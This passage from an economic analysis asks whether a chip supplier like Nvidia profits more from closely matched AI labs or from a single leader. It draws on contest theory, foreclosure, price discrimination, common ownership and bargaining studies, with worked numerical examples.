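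Experiments give mixed support to the discouragement effect. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people at random in simulated patent races and found that average effort was highest when the players were tied. But an earlier laboratory test of Harris and Vickers' model, which shares the title *Racing with uncertainty* with their paper, found that investment mostly didn't vary with the gap between players as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race didn't become more like a monopoly as the gap widened.

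*Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) also reports that stronger contestants departed from the equilibrium. One possible explanation in the paper is that they don't foresee the weaker side giving up. A leading lab might make the same mistake, or might not know how far behind its rival is, and so keep buying chips after it has already won the race.

### More than two labs

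Five labs are in the frontier race, and the number of competitors itself increases total spending. If $n$ labs with equal costs compete for a prize worth $V$, they spend $V(n-1)/n$ in total. For a prize worth 100, that is 50 for two labs, 66.7 for three and 80 for five. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* recalls that Tullock's suggestions for reducing wasteful spending included having fewer contestants and tilting the contest towards a chosen winner. A company that sells the contestants their equipment would want more contestants and an even contest.

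The supplier might not want all the labs to be equal, however. *On the optimal design of biased contests* (Fu and Wu, 2020) studies a designer who can favour or handicap each contestant. With two contestants, helping the weaker one raises its effort and stops the stronger one from slacking off. With three, helping one also changes how the other two respond to each other, and levelling the contest is not always best.

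In Fu and Wu's model, a contest designer who wants the most total effort keeps at least three contestants active whenever possible and holds each one's chance of winning below one half. The best rule may favour a middle-ranked contestant most, and if anyone has to drop out, it is the weakest. If a chip supplier were the designer, effort would correspond to a lab's spending, and favouring a lab would correspond to selling it cheaper chips. The supplier would then want several serious labs with none far ahead, but would have no reason to keep the weakest lab in the race.

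The best contest design depends on the designer's goal. According to Fu and Wu, a designer who cares only about the winner's effort would keep just the top two contestants. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, similarly found that in a large class of contests, a buyer seeking an innovation does best by inviting two firms and handicapping the more efficient one if they differ in efficiency. But Nvidia sells to the losers as well as the winner, so its interest is closer to maximizing total spending.

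#### Shutting out the strongest

The organiser of a contest can sometimes gain by excluding the favourite. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) showed this for lobbying, modelled as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the highest bid is certain to win. A politician may collect more by excluding the lobbyists who value the prize most.

Suppose three labs value winning at 100, 40 and 38. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, give the formula for expected spending, in which only the two highest valuations matter:

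$$\frac{(v_1+v_2)\,v_2}{2v_1}$$

With all three labs in the race, their spending totals 28 on average. The second-strongest lab is so outmatched that it bids nothing 60% of the time, and the strongest lab never needs to bid more than 40. Without the strongest lab, the other two are almost equal, and their spending totals 37 on average.

Gale and Stegeman then showed that this depends on the rule for choosing the winner. If the favourite has to beat every other bid by a set margin, the expected total can rise to about 88, and excluding the favourite never raises it further. Charging the leading lab more for chips would work somewhat like that margin, although a chip supplier doesn't choose who wins the AI race.

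Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proved that the exclusion principle also doesn't apply to Tullock's lottery, in which the highest bidder has the best chance of winning but can still lose. Fang's contestants differ in how much they value the prize, however. If labs value it equally but differ in their costs, the supplier can still gain by excluding the leader. With one lab at a cost of 1 per unit of effort and two at a cost of 3, removing the leader raises spending from 44.9 to 50 but cuts total effort from 28.6 to 16.7, so the supplier would earn more from a slower race.

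In practice, a leader cut off by Nvidia would look for other chips, so it seems far-fetched that Nvidia would refuse to sell to it at all. The result is mainly useful as a reason not to treat chip sales as a measure of how fast AI is advancing.

### Evidence from other industries

Studies of real companies mostly test whether tougher competition leads to more innovation, a slightly different question from whether close rivals race harder. The best-known study, *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), tests both. It matched patents to the accounts of 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. It gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often, and treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition.

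Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, forming an inverted U. The peak was near the median industry, where margins were about 5%. Innovation can also affect competition, but the inverted U remained when Aghion and colleagues used privatisations, the European single market and competition investigations to pick out changes in competition with little obvious link to innovation.

Their explanation uses a model in which two firms are either level or one step apart. Level firms innovate to escape from competing with each other, and the tougher that competition is, the more they gain by getting ahead. A laggard that catches up only earns a place in a level fight, which is worth less if the fight is tough. The rates at which a level firm and a laggard innovate are

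$$n_0 = \sqrt{h^2+2\Delta\pi}-h \qquad n_{-1} = \sqrt{h^2+n_0^2+2\pi}-h-n_0$$

Here $\pi$ is the leader's profit, and $h$ is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, at no cost. Δ measures competition between level firms, from ½ if they collude fully to 1 if they don't collude at all. Innovating at rate $n$ costs $n^2/2$. If the leader's profit is 0.5 and nobody can copy for free, the model gives:

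| | Full collusion | No collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation rate of each level firm | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Innovation rate of a laggard | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Research spending when the firms are level | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Research spending when they are a step apart | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Share of time the firms are level | 27% | 17% |

In the model, evenly matched firms spend several times as much on research as unequal ones, but the model exaggerates the difference. It assumes that a laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader innovates, so the leader can't extend its lead and, unlike any leading AI lab, spends nothing on research.

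The last row may matter more for a chip supplier. Tougher competition makes level firms work harder to pull ahead, so they stay level for less time. The British data are consistent with this, since more competitive industries had a wider average productivity gap between the best firm and the rest. An even race may therefore not last by itself, and a supplier that profits from one might have to keep restoring it.

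The study's most direct support for premise 4 comes from comparing industries by how close their firms were in productivity. At any given level of competition, industries with closely matched firms innovated more. But this comparison measures innovation by patents, not spending. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead, they again found an inverted U, but it wasn't statistically significant in the much smaller sample.

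Later studies disagree about the curve. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, review them:

- Hashmi found that competition reduced innovation in American data. He also showed that if leaders can get more than one step ahead, the relationship can be positive, negative or an inverted U, depending on how close the firms are.
- Correa argued that the original result came from a misspecified model. He found a positive relationship before 1982, when the United States set up a new court for patent appeals, and none afterwards.
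- Beneito and colleagues found a positive relationship in Spain. In their model, laggards innovate because they might otherwise go bankrupt, which offsets discouragement.

Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that more competition tends to go with more innovation. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so the assessment isn't fully independent. The Spanish result seems especially relevant to AI start-ups, which may lose their funding if they fall behind. Such a start-up might spend more as the gap widens, until it runs out of money.

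### Prices that even out a race

A supplier may make the race more even, without caring about the race, just by charging each customer what that customer will pay. In models by Katz (1987) and DeGraba (1990), a monopoly supplier sets a separate price per unit for each of several competing firms. Herweg and Müller (2010) explain in *Price Discrimination in Input Markets* that the firm with lower costs of its own pays more for the input. Its demand is less sensitive to price, so the supplier loses fewer sales by charging it more. Long and Soubeyran (1999) call this "discount reversal" in *Input Price Discrimination, Access Pricing, and Bypass*, since large buyers usually pay less per unit than small ones.

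Herweg and Müller work out a simple case in which two firms serve separate markets. The supplier has no costs, and in each market the final price is 1 minus the quantity sold. A firm with other costs of $k$ per unit then pays an input price of $(1-k)/2$. Suppose one firm has no other costs and its rival has costs of 0.4:

| | Same price for both | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Input price, efficient firm | 0.40 | 0.50 |
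| Input price, inefficient firm | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Total unit costs | 0.40 and 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.70 |
| Quantities bought | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| Supplier's income | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Charging each firm a separate price halves the cost gap between them. The supplier sells the same number of units but earns about 6% more, because some units move from the efficient firm to the inefficient one. Herweg and Müller also find that separate prices encourage new firms to enter, since the supplier can give a newcomer a discount without extending it to everyone else.

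The contest model shows what such prices could do to a race. Suppose the leader needs one chip per unit of effort and the laggard needs three, and that a chip costs 0.25 to make. If everyone pays a price of 1, the supplier's margin is 75%, about the same as Nvidia's. The supplier could even out the race from either side:

| | Leader pays | Laggard pays | Chips sold | Supplier's income | Supplier's profit | Total effort |
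|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | 1 | 1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 28.1 | 25 |
| Discount for the laggard | 1 | 0.33 | 100 | 50 | 25.0 | 50 |
| Surcharge for the leader | 3 | 1 | 33.3 | 50 | 41.7 | 16.7 |

The discount doubles the speed of the race but costs the supplier money, because it has to make so many more chips. The surcharge is much more profitable, and it slows the race. So a supplier that gains from an even race doesn't necessarily gain from speeding it up. The example overstates how freely a supplier can raise prices, because two labs in a Tullock contest spend the same total however expensive chips become, while real labs would turn to other chips or give up.

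Over time, discount reversal also weakens a firm's incentive to become more efficient. Herweg and Müller credit DeGraba with the point that a firm that cuts its own costs has to pay more for the input, so the supplier takes part of the gain. A lab that learned to train models with fewer chips would therefore keep less of the benefit.

#### When the strong customer has somewhere else to go

The prediction changes if customers can find another source. In *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination in Intermediate Good Markets*, Katz (1987) considered a supplier whose customers differ in their ability to make the input themselves. A large chain of shops gets a discount because, unlike a small local shop, it can credibly threaten to make the input. Long and Soubeyran found that such discounts can appear even if making the input doesn't get cheaper with volume.

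*Price Discrimination in Input Markets* (Inderst and Valletti, 2006) models a supplier whose customers can all switch to another source for a fixed cost. As in Inderst and Wey's 2010 model, that cost matters less to a firm that buys more, so the more efficient firm, which buys more, gets the lower price. If the firms compete, an improvement by one also raises the price its rival pays. Prices then widen the gap between customers instead of narrowing it. Inderst and Valletti think the usual monopoly model suits customers locked in to one supplier, and that theirs suits customers who are less locked in.

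A customer may also get a discount without credibly threatening to make the input itself. *The Welfare Effects of Third Degree Price Discrimination In Intermediate Good Markets* (O'Brien, 2002) presents a bargaining model in which a large chain can pay less because it would earn more than its rival if talks failed, or because it is better able to wait.

OpenAI relies on Nvidia, while Google has its own TPUs. Discount reversal is therefore most plausible between labs that both depend on Nvidia, and least plausible when the stronger lab has an alternative. Most labs rent their chips, so the cloud company they rent from could keep any discount for itself.

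### Shortages, paying users and secure leaders

When chips are sold out, the labs as a group can't buy more, so a more even race raises the supplier's income only if the supplier raises its price. Suppose only 37.5 chips are available in the contest example, and the laggard learns to use them as well as the leader does. At the old price of 1, the labs would want 50 chips. If the supplier raises the price to 1.33, it earns 50, a third more than before. If it keeps the price at 1, it earns the same as it did when the race was uneven. Either way, total effort rises from 25 to 37.5 because the laggard wastes fewer chips, but the limited supply keeps it from doubling.

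The limit is less strict for the labs than for Nvidia, because the labs could outbid the many chip buyers outside the frontier race. A closer race would then intensify without Nvidia selling more chips.

Labs also buy chips to serve paying users, which the contest model leaves out. If the two labs spent another 62.5 on serving users, evening out the race would raise their total spending from 100 to 112.5, an increase of an eighth instead of a third. Competition could also increase spending on serving users if it lowered prices and people used AI more. But lower prices would also reduce the profit from winning. Since a lab can move chips between training and serving users, an observer can't tell from its chip orders alone how hard it is racing.

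The theory is weakest at predicting what a lab does once it is far ahead. In the Tullock contest, the leader always spends as much as the laggard, so it would almost stop buying chips if the laggard gave up. But Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, modeled a race in which the first player to reach a finishing line takes the whole prize. They found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage of the race, if at all. A lab that expects large profits from a better model could therefore spend heavily with nobody close behind, and strengthening the laggard would add little to spending.

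A secure leader may also have more to lose than a challenger has to gain. Griffith and Van Reenen describe Gilbert and Newbery's argument about a monopolist and a possible entrant competing for the same innovation. If the monopolist earns 100 alone and each firm would earn 40 after entry, the monopolist would pay up to 60 to keep the entrant out, while the entrant would pay at most 40 to get in. Kenneth Arrow had argued the opposite, that a monopolist gains less from a new product because it partly replaces the firm's existing profits. Griffith and Van Reenen's earlier work with Blundell found that, within an industry, British firms with larger market shares tended to innovate more.

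## Why a supplier may prefer one strong customer

A price war between two equally good labs would shrink profit, which was mostly fixed in the bargaining and contest examples. One strong lab that charges high prices might then be a better customer for the supplier than two competing labs.

### Only one profit to take

Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses its power over one market to restrict output in another, for example by refusing to supply some of the companies that need its product. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) begins with an argument Robert Bork and Richard Posner made in the 1970s that foreclosure is not a concern. If a product has only one set of final users, there is only one monopoly profit to earn from them. A supplier that every producer depends on can take that profit through the price of its input, so it gains nothing by eliminating some of them.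 It may even lose, because rival producers can add variety or work at lower cost.

By this argument, Nvidia would be indifferent between supplying one lab and supplying several, or would slightly prefer several. But *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) showed that the argument fails if the supplier negotiates with each customer in private and can't commit to limiting its sales to the others.

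As a numerical example, suppose the price of a unit of AI service is 120 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit takes one chip, and there are no other costs. Supplier S makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to two equal labs, A and B.

1. The highest possible profit is 3,600, from selling 60 units at a price of 60. S could collect all of it by selling each lab 30 chips for 1,800.
2. Once B has agreed, S and A can do better between themselves. If A takes 45 chips instead of 30, the price of the service falls to 45 and A earns 2,025. S can charge A up to 225 more.
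3. B's 30 chips now bring in only 1,350, so B has overpaid by 450.
4. B can foresee this and refuses to pay 1,800 in the first place. A refuses for the same reason.
5. The orders settle at 40 chips each, where S can no longer gain by enlarging either one. The price is 40 and S gets 3,200, which is 11% below the maximum.

S would get the full 3,600 with only one lab, but 2,700 with three equal labs and 2,000 with five. Rey and Tirole add that the loss is greater when the buyers' products are close substitutes.

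The result depends on what each lab believes about its rival's deal. If B assumes that S always offers both labs the same terms, S cannot exploit B and keeps the full profit. Rey and Tirole describe a laboratory test by Martin and colleagues (2001), in which total output stayed close to the monopoly level when offers were public. Secret offers often led to higher output and lower profit, as the theory predicts. But the buyers' beliefs varied a lot, and the supplier rarely took all the profit unless it had merged with a buyer.

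#### A laggard in the middle is the worst

Hart and Tirole's buyers are identical, so their model doesn't directly compare a close race with an uneven one. Giving B an extra cost per unit does:

| B's extra cost | A's chips | B's chips | S's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (B gives up) | 60 | 0 | 3,600 |
| 45 | 55 | 10 | 3,125 |
| 24 | 48 | 24 | 2,880 |
| 10 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 2,989 |
| 0 (B has caught up) | 40 | 40 | 3,200 |

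S does best when B is out of the market and worst when B sells half as much as A, because B then takes customers from A but serves them at a higher cost. S would therefore like to help a lab that is already close to the leader, and would rather let a distant one fail. This is nearly the opposite of the result in the contest model, where the supplier gained most by rescuing a lab that was falling out of the race.

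The supplier's better bargaining position can also outweigh its loss from competition. In the two-lab bargaining example, S got 53.3 out of 100 with a weak laggard and 65 with a strong one. If the same rule applies when competition shrinks the total, S still does better with the strong laggard as long as the total stays above 65. An 11% loss in the total would leave S with 61.3. Rey and Tirole cite a similar result by Caprice, in which a dominant supplier facing a rival supplier gets a bigger share of a smaller total when there are more buyers.

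So a chip supplier would prefer a single leading lab only if competition between labs caused a severe price war, or if the supplier already had nearly all the bargaining power. Price wars are quite possible in AI because users can often switch between models easily. But they may be slow to affect chip sales, since labs that buy chips with investors' money can keep buying for some time without making a profit.

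### Exclusive deals and mergers

S could recover the full 3,600 by signing an exclusive contract with A that bars S from ever supplying B. Hart and Tirole doubt that such contracts are easy to enforce. A would have to monitor S's shipments, outside firms could buy chips and pass them on to B, and courts have often been hostile to exclusive contracts.

Passing chips on is an especially serious problem here because Nvidia would have to control whom the cloud companies rent to. Even a lab with chips in its own data centre can rent them to a competitor, as xAI agreed to do when it made a deal to rent Colossus to Anthropic.

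A merger with A would deal with the enforcement problem. Every chip sold to B would lower the merged firm's profit, so it would sell B none. But if B can buy from a less efficient supplier, Hart and Tirole find that the merged firm earns more by offering B the quantity it would have bought there, at a slightly lower price. So even if Nvidia owned OpenAI outright, it would probably keep selling to labs that could otherwise use Google's or Amazon's chips.

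Owning a customer can also drive away the others. Rey and Tirole discuss AT&T, which decided in 1995 to separate from its equipment business. The regional phone companies that bought its equipment were about to become its competitors, and they might have turned to other manufacturers, fearing that AT&T would favour itself. Nvidia's customers could react the same way if it merged with a lab, and the largest already have their own chips.

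Shortages can both weaken and strengthen a supplier's reasons to favor one customer. A visible limit on production protects customers, because they know the supplier can't flood the market after they sign. TSMC's limited packaging capacity may therefore already give Nvidia part of what an exclusive deal would. But Hart and Tirole also show that scarcity creates a separate reason to merge with a customer, so that scarce supplies go to that customer instead of its competitors. An excluded competitor may then leave the market, unless another supplier merges with it and shares its investment costs.

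When chips are plentiful, a supplier has a different motive for merging with a customer, which is to secure its orders. Hart and Tirole call this variant "scarce needs". If the other supplier and its customers all stay in the market, the merger only moves profit from one supplier to another, and the rival labs can still get all the chips they want. Nvidia could have this motive for investing in labs that might otherwise switch to TPUs, even if it never intended to disadvantage anyone.

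### What a stake in a lab changes

Buying shares is a milder way to tie a supplier's interests to a lab's. A large stake in one lab gives the supplier a reason to favour that lab, while stakes in all of them give it a reason to want less rivalry, since the supplier no longer gains when one lab wins sales from another.

Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a framework for measuring such effects. It separates an owner's financial interest, meaning its share of the profits, from its control over decisions. The managers of each firm maximise a weighted sum of what their shareholders earn on all their investments, and shareholders with more control get more weight. Lab A's managers will then value a dollar of lab B's profit at

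$$\lambda_{AB} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{iA}\,\beta_{iB}}{\sum_i \gamma_{iA}\,\beta_{iA}}$$

dollars of A's own profit. Here $\beta_{iA}$ and $\beta_{iB}$ are shareholder $i$'s shares of the two labs' profits, and $\gamma_{iA}$ is its share of control over A.

Suppose a chip supplier owns 10% of both lab A and lab B, and control is proportional to ownership. If a founder with no stake in B owns the other 90% of A, then λ, the weight A gives B's profit relative to its own, is about 0.01. If the other 90% is instead split equally among 900 small investors with no stake in B, λ is 0.92, and A treats B's profit almost like its own. The supplier's stake is the same size in both cases, so its effect depends heavily on who else owns the lab. If the stake carries no control, λ is zero.

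A chip supplier can influence the race without controlling a lab because, unlike an investment fund, it can decide who gets chips and on what terms.

#### The dispute over air fares

The best-known evidence that common ownership weakens competition comes from American airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same investment companies. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2015 draft, published in 2018) treated each route as a market, tracked fares for more than a decade, and estimated that common ownership raised fares 3–5% on the average route.

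Rising fares might attract investors, rather than common ownership raising fares. Azar and colleagues therefore also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which changed the ownership of airlines for reasons that probably had little to do with particular routes. Using this purchase, they estimated that common ownership raised fares by 10% or more. The purchase alone raised them by about 0.6%.

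Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that the correlation between common ownership and fares is probably spurious. The measure of common ownership combines data on shareholders with each airline's market share. The correlation remained when they used fake ownership data with the real market shares, but disappeared when they used the real ownership data with fake market shares.

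Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"*, replied that the test didn't hold market shares fixed as intended. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves. The test gave the departed airline a share of zero but left the other at 50%, so the measure changed even though ownership hadn't. After correcting the test, they found a larger effect than they had originally estimated. Dennis and colleagues published a "surrebuttal" the same year, still denying any effect.

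Researchers also disagree about how to treat bankruptcies. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they assumed that shareholders lose control or their claim to profits during bankruptcy. Tecu, who co-wrote the original study, responds in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years* (2021) that the original result gets stronger if those periods are left out. But O'Brien, who helped develop the underlying theory, argues in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) that the empirical work is poorly connected to it.

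For a chip supplier, the most useful part of this debate concerns investors who also own firms in other industries. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, model an economy in which one industry's expansion benefits the others. A firm's markup, the part of its price above cost, is then roughly proportional to

$$s + (1-s)\lambda_{\text{intra}} - \lambda_{\text{inter}}$$

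where $s$ is its market share, $\lambda_{\text{intra}}$ is the weight it puts on its competitors' profits, and $\lambda_{\text{inter}}$ is the weight it puts on profits in other industries. With five equal firms and no common ownership, the expression equals 0.2. If each firm gives its competitors' profits half the weight of its own, it rises to 0.6. If each also gives half weight to profits in other industries, it falls to 0.1, so prices end up lower than with no common ownership at all.

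Their airline data fit this pattern. Fares were higher where airlines shared owners with each other, and lower where they shared owners with firms in other industries. Tecu makes the related point that an investor who also owns shares in an airline's supplier or customer may want airlines to charge less and fly more. Nvidia is in that position with AI labs, because its main business is selling them what they need to expand.

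### Chip profits against investment gains

A simple comparison suggests that a chip supplier with stakes in the labs would usually lose more from lower chip sales than it would gain from weaker competition between them. Suppose Nvidia owned 10% of every lab, and weaker competition let the labs spend $1 billion less on chips and keep the money as profit. Nvidia's share of that profit would be $100 million, but at its gross margin of about 75%, it would lose roughly $750 million in profit on chips. It would need to own about three quarters of each lab to break even. That threshold would be lower if weaker competition also let labs charge users more, or if other buyers took the unsold chips.

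Nvidia's earnings from chips are also large compared with its investments. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) puts Nvidia's operating income at $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. At that rate, its largest announced investment, a September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, would equal less than four months of operating income.

Favouring one lab could be much cheaper for Nvidia than slowing all of them down. During a shortage, it can move chips from one lab to another without losing a sale. If this raised the value of a $100 billion stake in the favoured lab by 10%, Nvidia would gain $10 billion. But other customers might later lose trust and buy elsewhere, and losing sales equal to about 4% of the past four quarters' total would wipe out the gain. Nvidia therefore has good reason not to favour OpenAI openly, but less reason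 to avoid favouritism that its other customers wouldn't notice.

When Nvidia and OpenAI announced their investment plan, Rebecca Haw Allensworth, an antitrust professor at Vanderbilt, told Godoy of Reuters that the investment gave Nvidia a reason to refuse chips to OpenAI's competitors or offer them worse terms. Nvidia replied that it would "make every customer a top priority, with or without any equity stake".

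Jing, who previously worked on the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI partnerships, extended the concern to Nvidia's stakes in xAI and the neocloud CoreWeave in a 2026 ProMarket article. She warned that labs without Nvidia's backing, including non-profit and open-source developers, could find it harder to get chips, but said no public evidence suggested that Nvidia had favoured the companies it invests in. Jing holds Nvidia shares and has done confidential work for a company that sells GPUs.

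The lack of public evidence of favouritism is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can rarely see which customers waited for chips or what they paid. Nvidia may be tempted to favour one lab, but Jing goes too far in arguing that its duty to shareholders would require it to. Those shareholders also own the chip business, which would lose sales if other customers left. And because Nvidia has invested in competing labs, helping one can reduce the value of its stake in another.

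If Nvidia favours the lab in which it has the larger stake, it widens the gap between labs when that lab is ahead and narrows the gap when that lab is behind.

### Even field, single leader or neither

Nvidia doesn't seem to meet the conditions for preferring a single leader. It earns far more from selling chips than it could plausibly earn from its stakes in AI labs, and several labs could get accelerators from other suppliers. As long as buyers outside the frontier race compete for its chips, Nvidia may not care much which lab leads.

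| Condition | What the supplier should prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The leader bargains hard, and the laggard could take over much of its order | Even field | The supplier has a better alternative if talks with the leader fail |
| Closely matched labs spend more on chips, and the prize keeps most of its value | Even field | Sales or prices rise |
| Matched labs would fight a severe price war, and the supplier can't commit to limiting its sales | Single leader | Competition destroys profit that the supplier could have shared |
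| The supplier owns a large part of the leader, and other labs have no good alternative to its chips | Single leader | It shares the leader's gains and loses few other sales |
| The supplier can name its price and credibly limit its sales | Neither | It already takes the whole profit |
| Buyers outside the race would pay nearly as much for the chips | Neither | It can easily replace any lab's order |
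| The supplier owns most of every lab | Neither; it wants less rivalry, whoever leads | Lower spending by the labs adds more to its investments than it loses on chips |

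## How much bargaining power the chip buyers have

The case for premise 1 is strongest if Nvidia's customers have some bargaining power but still need its chips. Those customers include some of the world's richest companies, several of which make their own accelerators.

### Who the largest customers are

In the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia got 16% of its revenue from one direct customer. Over the first half of its financial year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, or 44% together. In the same half a year earlier, the two largest accounted for 20% and 15%.

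These revenue shares are a poor guide to bargaining power, because a direct customer may be a manufacturer that assembles racks for a cloud company. American companies normally have to disclose every customer above 10% of revenue, so two of the three customers must have dropped below 10% in the second quarter, after each accounting for at least 15% of revenue in the first. Nvidia's revenue still rose 18%.

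This change probably happened because many of the same chips took a different route, not because Nvidia replaced two of its biggest buyers within three months. Between the two quarters, sales to companies headquartered in Taiwan, home to many of the firms that assemble racks, rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion. Sales to American companies fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion.

A more useful measure is Nvidia's split of data-centre revenue by type of customer. With the October 2026 figures added, it gives:

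| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | All other data-centre customers | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 68% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Nvidia's sales to other customers are growing faster than its sales to hyperscalers, which should strengthen its position with the hyperscalers. However, some of the new buyers are neoclouds that depend on Nvidia's financial support, so they are not fully independent alternatives.

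Hyperscalers also buy many chips for outside customers to use. Huang told Patel in April 2026 that such customers use most of Amazon's Nvidia chips and all of Microsoft's and Oracle's. He gave no figures, and Nvidia's revenue tables don't separate these chips from the ones hyperscalers use themselves. The claim about Microsoft seems too strong, since Microsoft has its own AI products to run.

A cloud company can move its own models to its own chips once those chips are good enough, but it can't easily move a tenant whose code only runs on Nvidia's. Its threat to buy less from Nvidia is therefore credible only for the chips it uses itself and those it rents to tenants who would accept a substitute.

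Patel objected that the tenants who matter most are the big labs, which can afford to make other chips work. Huang rejected this and pointed to the tens of thousands of smaller AI companies that build on Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimate that the five frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power supports Huang for now. If the labs keep growing faster than everyone else, Patel's objection will become more important.

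### Whether size alone earns a discount

Studies of other industries find that the largest customers often don't get the lowest prices, or get them only under certain conditions.

Tasneem Chipty and Christopher Snyder studied American cable television in *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining* (1999). Cable operators bring viewers to a channel, and the channel sells advertising to reach them. Chipty and Snyder estimated how advertising revenue grew with the number of subscribers, because the shape of that relationship determines whether operators bargain better after a merger.

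For example, suppose a channel with $x$ million subscribers earns $x^2$ from advertising, and two operators bring it five million subscribers each. Losing one operator would cut the channel's revenue from 100 to 25, so each operator bargains over 75, or 150 between them. If they merge, they bargain over only 100. With an even split, merging reduces the operators' combined share from 75 to 50.

Chipty and Snyder's estimates suggested that the curve did bend upwards, so a merger would weaken the operators' bargaining position. They concluded that operators merged to become more efficient rather than to get better terms from channels.

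The cable example is the opposite of the earlier case of a supplier with rising costs, where large buyers had the advantage. Nvidia probably faces both effects. Bottlenecks make its last chips expensive to produce, which favours large buyers. But Huang also described a "flywheel" in which more users attract more software developers, who attract more users. If each new customer makes Nvidia's platform more valuable to the others, many small customers bargaining separately could get better terms overall than one large customer buying the same number of chips.

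Drug purchasing gives a more direct test of whether buyers need an alternative supplier to bargain. In *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (2010), Sara Ellison and Christopher Snyder compared the wholesale prices that different American buyers paid for antibiotics in the 1990s. Large drugstore chains got a modest discount on antibiotics that had competing suppliers, but none on antibiotics with only one supplier.

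Hospitals and health maintenance organisations, which provide care through their own networks of doctors, got larger discounts on drugs than drugstores did. They can restrict which drugs their doctors prescribe and so shift business between manufacturers. Even a large drugstore chain has to stock whatever doctors prescribe. A cloud company renting chips to customers who ask for Nvidia is much like the drugstore, while a lab that can run its models on several kinds of chip is more like the hospital.

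Kate Ho and Robin Lee studied a third kind of buyer, health insurers, in *Insurer Competition in Health Care Markets* (2017). They used Californian data on hospital admissions, insurance claims and enrolment to estimate a model of bargaining between hospitals, insurers and an employer. They then simulated what would happen if one insurer disappeared.

Having fewer rivals can help or hurt an insurer negotiating with hospitals. It loses fewer members if it drops a popular hospital, so it can more easily hold out for a lower price. But it may also charge higher premiums, and hospitals can demand a share of the extra money. In Ho and Lee's simulations, hospital prices rose in some markets and fell in others, by as much as 15%.

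The first effect resembles the way a close rival makes it riskier for a lab to give up Nvidia's chips, and the second resembles a price war between labs. Ho and Lee's results come from a simulation rather than an actual merger, but they are a good reason not to assume that either effect is always larger than the other.

Taken together, these studies suggest that Nvidia's large customers have much more bargaining power if they can use someone else's chips.

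### What the labs could use instead

The alternatives vary a great deal from lab to lab:

| Lab | Main accelerators | Alternatives to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | TPUs | Already in use, and made for its parent company |
| Anthropic | TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia | Already in use, but it depends on Google and Amazon |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Its own chip for inference, and contracts for AMD and Trainium chips |
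| Meta | Mostly Nvidia | Its own chips, in development |
| xAI | Nvidia | No established alternative |

TPUs have the strongest record. Patel pointed out that Google and Anthropic had used them to train Gemini and Claude, arguably two of the top three AI models at the time. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to one million TPUs. In April 2026, it announced a further deal for several gigawatts of computing power with Google and Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google produce TPUs. Labs often measure large orders by the electrical power the chips need, because the number of chips a gigawatt can run varies widely by chip model.

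Amazon's Trainium chips have two large customers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity as part of a wider deal in which Amazon invested in OpenAI.

In October 2025, OpenAI and AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, announced plans for OpenAI to use six gigawatts of AMD chips. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The last target is $600, at which the shares would be worth $96 billion. For OpenAI, this works like a very large discount on the chips, although AMD's shareholders pay for it and its value depends on the share price.

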